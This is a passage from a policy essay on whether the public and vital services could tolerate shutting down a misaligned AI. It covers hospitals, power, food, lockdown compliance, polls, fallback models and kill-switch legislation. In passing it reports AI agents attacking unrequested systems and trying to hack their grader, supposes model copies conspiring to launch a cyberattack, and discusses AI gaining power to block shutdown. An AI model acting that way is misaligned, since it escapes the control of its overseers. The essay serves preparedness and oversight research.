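The published version of the study, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), found that patient numbers recovered within three weeks. But among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent, enough to turn 3 deaths per 100 patients into about 4. Because these patents were admitted before the attack, a change in who came to the hospital cannot explain the rise. Straw and colleagues report the study's estimate that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients in all.

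These hospitals treated at least three-quarters of their normal number of patients, and their doctors and nurses still had their skills. But patients died because staff lacked information and worked more slowly. As with Walkerton's water, the volume of service did not reflect the fall in quality. Teaching doctors to work without AI would not prevent such deaths if the doctors could not find out which drugs a patient was taking.

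Evidence about hospitals near an attacked one conflicts. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at these hospitals, but Straw and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues that found worse outcomes. Among people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. The study covered fewer than a hundred cardiac arrests, so chance could account for some of the drop. Either way, a national shutdown would leave no unaffected hospitals nearby to take the extra patients.

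Straw and colleagues also describe cancer doctors who had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. At one centre, infusion visits initially fell by 63 percent, and staff rationed treatment by how soon patients risked organ damage and how much pain they were in. This protects the patients whom delay would harm most only if someone has kept a record of who they are.

### What AI does in hospitals and drug supply in 2026

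A shutdown of advanced AI models would be milder than these attacks if ordinary computers stayed on, because hospitals would keep their patient records, laboratory machines and infusion pumps. Hospitals mostly use AI as an addition to these systems, to mark possible strokes and tumours on scans, draft doctors' notes, warn that a patient may be getting worse and help schedule beds and operations. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Many of these devices, like some grid forecasting tools, rely on small models that could stay on.

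Drug companies use AI to forecast demand, inspect vials for defects and choose which molecules to test. Wholesalers and pharmacies use it to decide what to order. As with groceries, losing the forecasts would cause some shortages and waste. Pharmacists could reduce the risk of shortages by ordering more of the most important drugs. Sudden hoarding by patients and hospitals could be a bigger problem than the bad forecasts.

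For now, doctors could work without most of this AI, though more slowly, because they have generally kept enough practice, at least where AI only assists them. Hospitals could become much more dependent on AI by cutting staff. If AI let one radiologist do the work of three, a shutdown would leave a hospital able to read only a third of its scans, even if that radiologist's skill was perfect. If 40 percent of the scans were urgent, some patients would come to harm on the first day. Training a new radiologist takes a decade or more, so the hospital would need a simpler tool or retired staff it could call back.

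A payment system failure can also interrupt treatment. In February 2024 a cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which processes American insurance claims, left many pharmacies unable to check whether an insurer would pay. Although pharmacists had the medicine in stock and knew how to dispense it, some patients had to pay the full price or leave without it.

### Power, water, food and medicine compared

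The table covers a shutdown in which all advanced AI models stop running but ordinary computers and networks stay on. The limits are approximate. "Relearning can wait" means people could regain the skill after the shutdown without irreversible harm.

| Function | Time until irreversible harm | Buffer | Minimum service | Can relearning wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Seconds for the grid, a day or two for some people | Usually hours | Supply for essential users, with planned cuts for others | Not for rationing and restarting, but yes for efficient scheduling |
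| Water and sewage | Hours for sewage, days for drinking water | Half a day to two days of treated water | 15 to 20 litres of safe water per person a day | Not for treatment and testing, but yes for saving energy |
| Food distribution | Days for babies on formula, weeks for most adults | Days in shops and homes | About three-quarters of normal deliveries, or less, evenly shared | Yes, if people can deliver a short list of staples from the start |
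| Farming | Hours for some livestock, months for people | At least 21 months in the US, much less in most countries | Enough crops for people to eat, with less for animals and fuel | Usually, for a season or more |
| Emergency care | Minutes to hours | Almost none | Prompt care for nearly every urgent case | No |
| Continuing treatment | A day or two without insulin, a week or two without dialysis | From nothing to about 90 days of medicine per patient | Nearly all essential doses, and about two-thirds of dialysis for a time | Not for giving treatment, but yes for routine paperwork |
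| Drug manufacture | Weeks to months for most drugs | Often weeks, and uneven | Enough essential drugs of safe quality | Often, if stocks outlast the training |
| Medical research | Years, except in an epidemic | Existing treatments | Close to zero for a time | Yes |

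## How long the drop would last and whether people would accept it

The fourth premise of the lockdown reply is that the fall in output would end, or settle at a level people can bear, and that they would accept it until then. Even if power, water, food and medicine stay above their minimum levels, voters who think the losses have lasted too long or are too unfair can press their government to switch a dangerous AI back on.

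### Three ways a shutdown could end

Engineers may repair the AI or build a replacement that people can trust. People may gradually return to what they produced before AI. Or output may settle permanently below that level. The table compares these endings for an imaginary country whose yearly output was 100 units before AI and 150 with it, and drops to 80 on the day of the shutdown.

| Ending | Output after the shutdown | Loss over ten years, in years of AI-era output | What the public has to do |
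|---|---|---|---|
| The AI returns | 80 for three years, then 150 | 1.4 | Wait, without knowing for how long |
| People regain their earlier level | Rises steadily from 80 to 100 over ten years | 4.0 | Retrain, change jobs and live on less than they did with AI |
| Output settles lower | Rises from 80 to 90 over five years, then stays there | 4.2 | Accept a lower standard of living for good |

The lockdowns most resemble the first ending, because output recovered once people could return to their old jobs. In the second ending, people have to rebuild output themselves, and after ten years they still produce a third less than they did with AI. Older people may see that as a return to normal, but people who started work after AI arrived have never lived on so little. If the economy then grew by 2 percent a year, it would take about another 20 years to return to 150.

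For the first five years, the second and third endings look identical, so a government could not honestly promise a full recovery or rule one out. The third ending still fits the lockdown reply, as long as every vital function stays above its minimum. But it would require people to agree on who should permanently have less, as well as to be patient.

Nobody knows how long it would take to repair a misaligned AI. Buterin's proposed pause in computing would last one to two years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he means slower progress, during which researchers could still study today's models. He compares safety research on the much weaker models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting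 on bacteria. If a shutdown took advanced models away from researchers too, the repair could therefore take much longer.

There would also be pressure to declare the AI repaired too early. Officials who lifted a lockdown too soon could impose it again, but they might not be able to shut down a dangerous AI a second time. Companies can even restart a system by accident. Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after its release, because users had taught it to write offensive messages. According to Second Thoughts, the company accidentally put it back online a week later.

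Expecting the AI to return can make the other endings worse. An employer who thinks the AI will be back next year has little reason to pay for an 18-month training course. If the repair then takes ten years, the country has wasted the time it could have spent relearning the work.

### Soft and hard points of no return

*AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, an essay discussed on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two points after which it is too late to switch AI off. After the "hard" point, AI systems are powerful enough to stop people from turning them off. After the "soft" point, people could still turn them off but no longer want to, for instance because AI is too entangled with the economy, the armed forces or their romantic relationships. According to the essay, the soft point will probably come first and is about as hard to reverse.

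People can quickly become attached to an AI model. One reader pointed out that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in 2025, then brought it back for paying customers because users still wanted it even though they had a newer model.

Another reader objected that it is odd to call the present lack of political will a point of no return, since a collapse in employment could bring opponents of AI to power. The author replied that the term refers to a later stage, when AI interests have captured so much of society that no independent will to govern remains. This answers the objection but makes the claim harder to prove. Polls can show that people do not want a shutdown now, but to show that they could never come to want one, the author would need evidence that elections, courts and newspapers could no longer change the outcome.

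The objection also depends on political will recovering in time. If voters turn against AI four years after the soft point but AI reaches the hard point after three, their change of mind comes too late. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover* describes a similar possibility, in which even fairly weak AI earns so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown long before AI has power of its own.

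Preparation can delay the point at which people would no longer accept a shutdown. If people believe that a shutdown would cut off their water, they have good reason to oppose it however dangerous the AI is. Once a waterworks has shown that it can run without AI, that reason disappears, though investors and users attached to the AI would still have their own reasons to object.

### Why decision-makers wait

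Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, argues that the people in charge would put off a shutdown even if they could carry one out. The losses would fall on particular people, such as employees, shareholders and customers, while everybody on Earth would share the benefit of avoiding an uncertain disaster. Suppose a shutdown would cost 50,000 employees and investors $1 million each, or $50 billion in total, and remove a risk that each of eight billion people would pay $10 to avoid. The world would gain overall, because the benefit is worth $80 billion. But the people losing $1 million each would have a strong reason to fight the decision, while few others would campaign for a benefit worth $10 to them.

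Newman's main example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Senior employees were each about to receive millions of dollars from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's departure would have ended the sale. The board gave way to pressure and took him back within days.

The evidence may also arrive late and be unclear, which makes each short delay look reasonable. As Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in 2005, the mayor resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm arrived, and more than 70,000 people could not get out. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch. By the time the storm was clearly becoming a hurricane, it was too late to move the rocket. The rocket survived and flew within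 a week, which may encourage managers to take the same risk again.

Someone who acts early to prevent a disaster may never be able to prove that the action was necessary. If NASA had postponed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger because of the cold, the shuttle would not have exploded, and critics could have called the delay a waste.

One of Newman's readers drew the opposite lesson from the OpenAI case. The reader thinks people accepted Altman's dismissal at first because they assumed he had done something bad, and turned against the board only when it gave no good reason. The reader concludes that a company with a real reason to switch off its AI would succeed. Newman agrees that the board failed to explain itself, so the two differ mainly over how convincing the evidence of a dangerous AI would be. Unlike a hurricane, which shows up on satellite pictures, a misaligned AI may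 look like a good product until it does something terrible.

Events in 2026 give each side some support. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei warned that people could easily dismiss the incident because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But warnings had changed what AI executives said in public. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on one Saturday in September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours.

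Companies have since taken more modest steps. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also plans to wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Neither step takes anything away from people who use AI today, so they don't show how a company would respond to a warning that meant switching off a product its customers rely on.

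A dramatic warning might not persuade the public either. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that political groups now get their news from such different sources that the kind of event that once united people may no longer do so. After an AI accident, some people could blame the AI and others a careless operator, and the company could honestly say it was still investigating.

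### How long people complied with lockdowns

Lockdowns are a better test of whether people keep accepting a burden after officials impose it. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) measured how behaviour changed after the first month of compulsory restrictions, allowing for changes in how strict the rules were. It combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, recorded on a five-point scale, with mobile-phone data from 124 countries.

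| Behaviour | Change after five to six months | Change after seven to nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | Down 0.68 points | Down 0.54 points |
| Avoiding going out | Down 0.54 points | Down 0.46 points |
| Share of time spent at home | Down 6.8 percentage points | Down 6.0 percentage points |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues | Up 19.3 percentage points | Up 15.6 percentage points |
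| Wearing a mask | Up 0.73 points | Up 0.99 points |

People became less willing to keep their distance as the COVID-19 pandemic went on, but most did not stop. The largest drop in the survey answers was about a sixth of the scale's range, and some of it later reversed. In Britain, about one in seven of some 50,000 volunteers reported following the guidelines much less over time, but this group still rated its compliance at roughly 5 out of 7 in February 2021. Volunteers for a COVID-19 study were probably more careful than other people.

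People seem more willing to keep up a change that is easy and becomes a habit. Wearing a mask takes little effort and soon becomes routine, whereas staying away from friends gets harder with time. Some losses from an AI shutdown would also be easy to get used to. People who had to write their own emails again would probably stop noticing after a few months, but a family living on half its former income might find each month harder than the last.

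*Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes an experiment in Germany in which people judged imaginary lockdowns. A longer duration reduced their acceptance most, while the number of activities covered made little difference. A survey in Spain also found that people were less willing to stay at home the longer the confinement would last. This counts against premise 4, because an AI shutdown has no natural end date. The public might prefer a broad, short shutdown to a narrow, long one, but the broad one would take away more of the computers needed to keep vital functions going.

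The evidence that clear danger changes behaviour is mixed. Physical distancing increased again around October and November 2020, when many countries had a second wave of infections. Trends in deaths, together with temperature and Internet searches about the virus, accounted for part of the pattern. In the Netherlands, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 people from December 2020 to March 2022. Their support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, but their behaviour stayed mostly stable.

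But a successful AI shutdown would remove the visible danger on the first day. Infections kept reminding people why they were staying at home, but after a shutdown people would see only empty shelves and lost jobs. If support depends on visible danger, it could fall fastest after the most successful shutdowns. Governments could publish evidence of what the AI had been doing, though they would have to persuade people who had never seen it do any harm.

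An AI shutdown would need the cooperation of fewer people than a lockdown, because a few data-centre operators can switch off a model for everyone, whereas millions of households had to decide every day whether to stay at home. People with copies of a model on their own computers could evade the shutdown, as Italians evaded the ChatGPT ban with virtual private networks. Everyone else could oppose it mainly by voting or protesting. A government could therefore keep the AI off for a while after most people stopped supporting the shutdown, but a democratic one would eventually face an election.

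Officials can also underestimate how much hardship people will tolerate. Early in the pandemic, British government scientists cited "behavioural fatigue" as a reason to delay a strict lockdown, and behavioural scientists objected that there was little evidence for it. Later research found some fatigue. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* covered 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, and those who felt more worn out reported following the advice less. But people kept up burdensome precautions for longer than the early warnings implied. Leaders who assume that the public will not tolerate an AI shutdown could make the same mistake.

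### What Americans tell pollsters

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a group that studies AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the United States. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 percent disagreed. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 74 percent agreed. The question was about whether the switch should exist, so the answers don't show how long voters would accept a drop in output if it were used.

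In the same poll, support for a drastic measure depended heavily on the alternative. Given a choice between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63 percent of voters chose the ban, but only 21 percent did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. A company that wanted to keep a dangerous AI running could therefore offer to fix the problem while the system stayed on. Many voters might prefer that to a shutdown, even if engineers doubted that the fix would work.

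Other polls had similar results. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a survey in which 64 percent held that view. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also considered economic growth highly important, so it is unclear which they would choose if they could not have both.

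Pollsters could test premise 4 better by specifying the loss of income and how long it would last, with a question such as "Would you accept a fifth less income for two years to keep a dangerous AI switched off?" They could vary both numbers, much as the German researchers did with hypothetical lockdowns. Even then, people who accept a loss in a survey may object when it happens.

### Shutting down alone

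If only one company switches off its AI, it may bear the full cost of doing so while removing only part of the danger. If four companies each run a system with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 3.9 percent. When one company stops, that chance falls to about 3 percent, and the company loses its customers to the other three.

If only one of the systems is dangerous, its owner can remove the whole danger by shutting it down. Society loses little because customers can move to a rival's AI, but the owner may go bankrupt. The company would therefore find it hard to choose a shutdown that the public could easily bear, which is a reason to let someone else order it.

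Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time, but did not do so alone because of competition, the prospect of record-breaking share sales and a White House that did not want to lose its lead over China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is wary of letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's leaders may be sincere, but they had a lot to lose from stopping.

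Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. A shutdown of one to two years would last four to eight times as long as that lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. To keep that promise, the company would have to give up far more than it has so far.

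Countries face a similar problem. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He had argued in January 2026 that if democracies stopped, those states "would simply keep going". A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* replied that whether countries could cooperate on a slowdown may be as hard to predict as whether AI will turn out misaligned.

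Amodei's argument is about developing better AI, and is weaker for a system already known to be misaligned. A rival government gains nothing from an AI it cannot control, so convincing evidence of the fault would give it a reason to switch off its own copies. If the fault affected only one country's design, the others would have no such reason. Rivals might also suspect that a warning was a trick. The government giving the warning would have to share enough evidence to convince them, and that evidence could reveal how the AI worked.

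A country that shut down alone could still import food, medicine and machines from countries with working AI, just as Spain drew on French power after its blackout. This would make premise 3 easier to satisfy than in a worldwide shutdown. But while the country waited, its voters would see neighbouring countries grow richer and know what they were giving up. If the dangerous AI was also running abroad, they would still not be safe.

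### Sharing the losses

The same total loss can be bearable or ruinous depending on how it is spread. If a shutdown cuts a country's income by 10 percent and everyone loses the same share, each person loses 10 percent of their income. If the whole loss falls on one-fifth of the people, and they had average incomes, they lose half. These people would have a strong reason to campaign to switch the AI back on, and the rest may not care enough to stop them.

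People who had lost work to AI might welcome a shutdown, because employers would need workers for those jobs again. The largest losers could be investors in AI companies, people who had built businesses on AI, and patients waiting for treatments that it was helping to develop. Taxes and payments could spread the financial losses, as income support did in 2020, but they could not compensate patients who died before a treatment was ready.

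In a passage quoted by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was willing to bear significant costs itself because of a credible danger, but that regulation meant "forcing a wide range of actors to bear economic costs". Almost any large shutdown would impose such costs. A dairy that used AI to plan its deliveries did not build the dangerous system and may have had no say in how its makers tested it. Its owners could reasonably ask why they should lose their business while the AI company's early investors keep their profits.

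Petherick and colleagues found that physical distancing declined less in countries where people tended to trust each other. They did not show that trust was the cause, but people may plausibly put up with a loss for longer if they believe that others are doing the same. A government that let a few powerful firms keep a banned AI, or compensated shareholders before workers, could lose public support even if total output was recovering.

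## Arrangements that keep vital work going without AI

A shutdown would cause less hardship, and less argument over who bears it, if the people who run vital services had prepared for it. Preparation can improve every term in the shortfall test. Trained crews raise initial output, drills speed recovery, and stocks enlarge the buffer. Rationing plans lower the minimum service, because a smaller supply is enough if it goes first to those who would be harmed without it.

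The next table applies these measures to the earlier invented example, in which output rises from 0.3 to a minimum of 0.6 over 60 days.

| Preparation | Buffer needed (days of normal service) |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Drills make output rise one and a half times as fast | 6 |
| Trained crews start at 0.4 | 4 |
| A rationing plan lowers the minimum to 0.5 | 4 |
| All three | Less than 1 |

A grocery distributor might find it cheaper to store nine days of food than to maintain other arrangements for working without AI. Power grid operators don't have that option because they can store so little electricity.

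The best time to prepare is while people who know the old ways of working can still teach them. Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and companies to add safeguards now, before AI is so deeply built into infrastructure that reversing course becomes too expensive. They base their recommendations on established ways of reducing the risks of new technology. As a warning, they cite the utilities that began connecting their systems to the Internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

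### Switching to an older model

The quickest way to raise output just after a shutdown is to let another machine take over. A 2024 proposal for "safe fallback" would require companies that sell AI services to plan for this. If a model became dangerous, the company would shut it down and move customers to a weaker model that it had more reason to trust, or to software without AI, until engineers fixed the fault. The proposal compares this to rules that require hospitals to keep backup generators.

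In the author's example, written before the real GPT-5 was released, a company uses GPT-5 to watch its network for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of the model are conspiring to launch an attack. It alerts customers who use GPT-5 for cyberdefence and immediately sends their requests to GPT-4, reworded to suit the older model. GPT-4 is worse at the job, so the customer puts human security experts on call, and OpenAI watches more closely for attempts to get round the model's safeguards. GPT-5 returns only after engineers have analysed the threat and fixed the fault. Both companies have tested these steps in advance.

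The author had spent only about 15 hours on the idea and left open what each service should fall back to. But the idea suits the shutdown of a single model well, because nobody has to relearn anything and switching off the new model frees chips to run the old one.

The main objection to falling back on an older model is that it may have the same fault. Two models from one company often share training methods and data, and engineers may have noticed the problem in the newer one only because it was capable enough to do damage. A weaker model with the same bad goals might be safe to use for a while, but someone would have to establish that during an emergency.

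The last model without the fault may also be much older than the current one. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and engineers trace the fault to a training method it adopted two years ago. The newest model they can trust is then about six releases behind. It may be unable to do work that customers have since handed over to later models, and their software may no longer work with it.

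Even a trustworthy older model needs a data centre. Pendleton and colleagues note that AI depends on power, water and telecommunications, and that those services increasingly depend on AI. A model in a distant data centre is therefore a poor fallback for restarting the grid that powers it. Vital functions need a second fallback that uses only ordinary software and people. This is also the only kind that would still work if all advanced models were shut down.

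### Proving that a plant can run for 72 hours

Many organisations assume they could "just switch to manual", but few have tried it. A more recent proposal would require each institution to show that it could run without AI for 72 hours under stress, in whichever week it is asked. The proposal gives details for chemical plants. These already have separate safety systems that shut equipment down when, for example, the pressure gets too high, whether or not the AI is working. AI mostly advises the operators, although in a 35-day field test in Japan, an AI system controlled part of a plant by itself.

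Under this proposal, a plant would first define the triggers for taking control away from the AI. These include bad sensor data, unstable adjustments, conditions close to a safety limit, and an operator's sense that the AI's advice contradicts the instrument readings. The plant would also authorize console operators to switch the AI off without waiting for a specialist, and the shift supervisor to decide how long to leave it off. Cybersecurity staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision.

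The crew would then have a fixed time, such as 30 minutes, to bring the equipment under safe manual control and steady it within set limits. Once the AI was back in service, it would at first only give advice while people kept running the plant. Managers could then see whether staff could still recognize and reject wrong advice.

The author illustrates this with an imaginary exercise at a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling them. An AI has helped run the column for three years. It starts recommending more aggressive settings, the controls swing back and forth, and security staff notice suspicious activity in the AI's software. The crew switches it off and expects to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes. This takes much longer because the AI used to sort the alarms, summarise the safety limits and coordinate with neighbouring equipment. One junior operator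 realises that their only experience of running the column without the AI comes from training slides.

All of this is plausible, but no plant has reported such an exercise. The delay is the author's guess, so plants would need to run drills to find out how long their crews take.

A 72-hour test covers the handover, the most dangerous moment for a service without a buffer, but is much less informative about a shutdown that lasts for months. Suppose a plant has 20 operators to fill ten posts day and night. For three days they can alternate 12-hour shifts and cover all 720 hours. If they go back to a 40-hour week, they can work only 800 of the 1,680 hours the posts require each week, so the plant would pass the test and then have to leave more than half of its posts empty.

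Stocks can hide a problem in the same way. Suppose people can provide 30% of normal service without AI, the minimum needed is 60%, and the plant has stock equal to one day of normal service. The crew would pass a 72-hour test with 10% of the stock left, then run out on the fourth day. A short test can also miss problems because suppliers still have their AI and staff can put off repairs until the test is over.

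Inspectors could correct for some of this by recording the hours worked and the stocks used, then calculating how long the plant could continue. A longer trial would be better. A company with 12 similar plants could run each of them without AI for one month a year, so that one plant is always running without it. If each plant produces 20 percent less without AI, the company loses about 1.7 percent of its yearly output, and every crew gets a month of practice in ordinary conditions.

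Practising on live equipment can be dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of how to power its cooling pumps in a blackout. Plants where a mistake could kill people should start in a simulator, then test one piece of equipment at a time.

### Whether drills preserve skill

Aviation has the longest experience of keeping people ready to take over from machines. American airline pilots must use a simulator to practise manual departures and arrivals, slow flight and recovery from stalls. The regulator also encourages them to fly by hand on ordinary flights, but mostly leaves the choice to airlines and crews.

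In a 2014 study, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and read its instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. A drill in which staff turn valves on instruction could therefore miss the skills most likely to have faded.

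Drills also have to be frequent. In a 2019 trial by Anderson and colleagues, hospital staff practised cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) at different intervals for a year. At the end, 58 percent of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26 percent of those who practised every three months and 15 percent of those who practised once a year. Running a waterworks is a very different skill, so the best interval may differ. Still, a yearly AI-off drill may not keep staff competent, even if it is enough to reveal a problem such as a missing manual.

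Hospitals' rules for backup power show how specific such a requirement can be. In the United States, emergency generators must supply critical equipment within ten seconds. Hospitals run them under load for at least 30 minutes a month, and for four hours every three years. Yet when Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, flooding knocked out backup power at NYU Langone Medical Center, and staff had to evacuate about 300 patients. A generator that passes routine tests may still fail in a flood, which is a good reason to insist on tests "under stress".

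People can also keep their skills by doing some of the work every day. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for "bounded autonomy", or limits on what AI may decide by itself in critical infrastructure, because cascading failures and crises can go beyond what the AI's training prepared it for. These limits would also leave people with regular decisions to make. That may preserve their judgement better than occasional drills, though it gives up some of the savings from using AI.

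### What the law requires

Lawmakers have paid more attention to whether companies can shut down an AI than to keeping the services that depend on it running. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant halting training and every copy of the model under their control. When shutting a model down, developers would have had to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

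That clause gave the job to a company that might know little about the risk. If a water company buys its control software from one firm, which rents a model from another, the model's developer may not know that the water company exists. The clause also didn't require the water company to prepare a fallback. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. A year later he signed another AI law by the same senator, which focuses on transparency (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025).

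The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with obligations that phase in over several years. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, consider the practical effectiveness of this requirement debatable. A safe stop also may not keep the service running. A controller that closes every valve may be in a safe state while the town has no water. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust, but does not require them.

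The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is before the U.S. Congress, is the bill that comes closest to requiring a fallback. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down its AI after certain incidents. These include interference with a shutdown, a loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. A company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

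When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations "to a backup system or an earlier version", which is essentially the safe fallback proposal. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Both duties concern the general rules, and the Secretary would not have to impose the fallback requirement. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not separately require the Secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown itself could do.

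Users of the AI would have few rights. Once the order arrives, the company must notify them as far as practicable, so a hospital might learn of the order as the service stops. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and can later go to court, although its request does not suspend the order. The bill gives the hospital no such right and does not provide compensation for customers who lose the service.

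Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

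As written, the bill might not cover the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, but the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others.

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, describes two more proposals from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act is another kill-switch bill. McEachran advises organisations to make their own plans for a shutdown. This is sensible because Colgan and colleagues found that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to do it. Lawmakers could fill part of this gap by putting duties on the users of AI too, such as requiring a water company to show that it could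 manage without a model before relying on it.

### Paying for spare people

The most expensive part of preparation is likely to be paying people to stay in practice at work that a machine does better. Operators at American nuclear power plants typically spend about one week in six in training, much of it in simulators. A waterworks that copied this schedule would need a fifth more operators to fill the same shifts. Many managers would see the extra staff as waste, especially if they had bought the AI to employ fewer operators.

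Reservists would cost less than full-time staff. A former operator who returns for ten days a year works about 4.5 percent of a normal year, so 100 of them would cost less than five full-time salaries. But this works only while former operators are available, since ten days a year may not be enough to train a beginner.

Whether a reserve is worth its price depends mostly on how likely a shutdown is. Suppose a water company with a million customers spends £5 million a year on spare staff. If the chance of a long AI shutdown is 1 percent a year, the reserve is worth the money if it would prevent at least £500 million of harm when one happens. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it would have to prevent £5 billion. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, so people who disagree about the danger from AI will also disagree about the reserve.

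However, the same people would be useful in much more common events, such as ordinary software failures and cyberattacks like the one on the grocery distributor UNFI. Including these events makes a reserve easier to justify to someone who thinks misaligned AI is a fantasy.

A company that pays for spare staff can lose business to rivals that do not. Voluntary preparation would probably not last in food distribution, where profit margins are thin. A rule that applied to every competitor would remove this disadvantage, though shoppers would pay slightly more. Water companies are usually local monopolies, so a regulator could let them add the £5 to customers' bills.

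AI companies could pay instead, through a levy on what they sell to vital services. The argument for a levy is that these companies keep the profits from services' dependence on AI, while everyone else shares the damage from a shutdown. A levy would also raise the price of AI for a waterworks, so its managers would consider the cost of a fallback before they replaced their operators. AI companies would pass some of the levy on to customers, and governments might spend the money on something else. But the sums involved are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are expected to put into AI, according to Pendleton and colleagues, who argue that the current boom can bear the cost of making infrastructure more resilient.

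A government could compensate organisations for their losses in a shutdown only if they had recently passed a test of working without AI. This would reward preparation and weaken opposition to the shutdown. If the government promised to cover every customer's losses, fewer would prepare, but if it promised nothing, those who depended on AI would have more reason to fight the shutdown. Small hospitals and rural waterworks would need help before the test, because they are the least able to pay for the staff needed to pass it.
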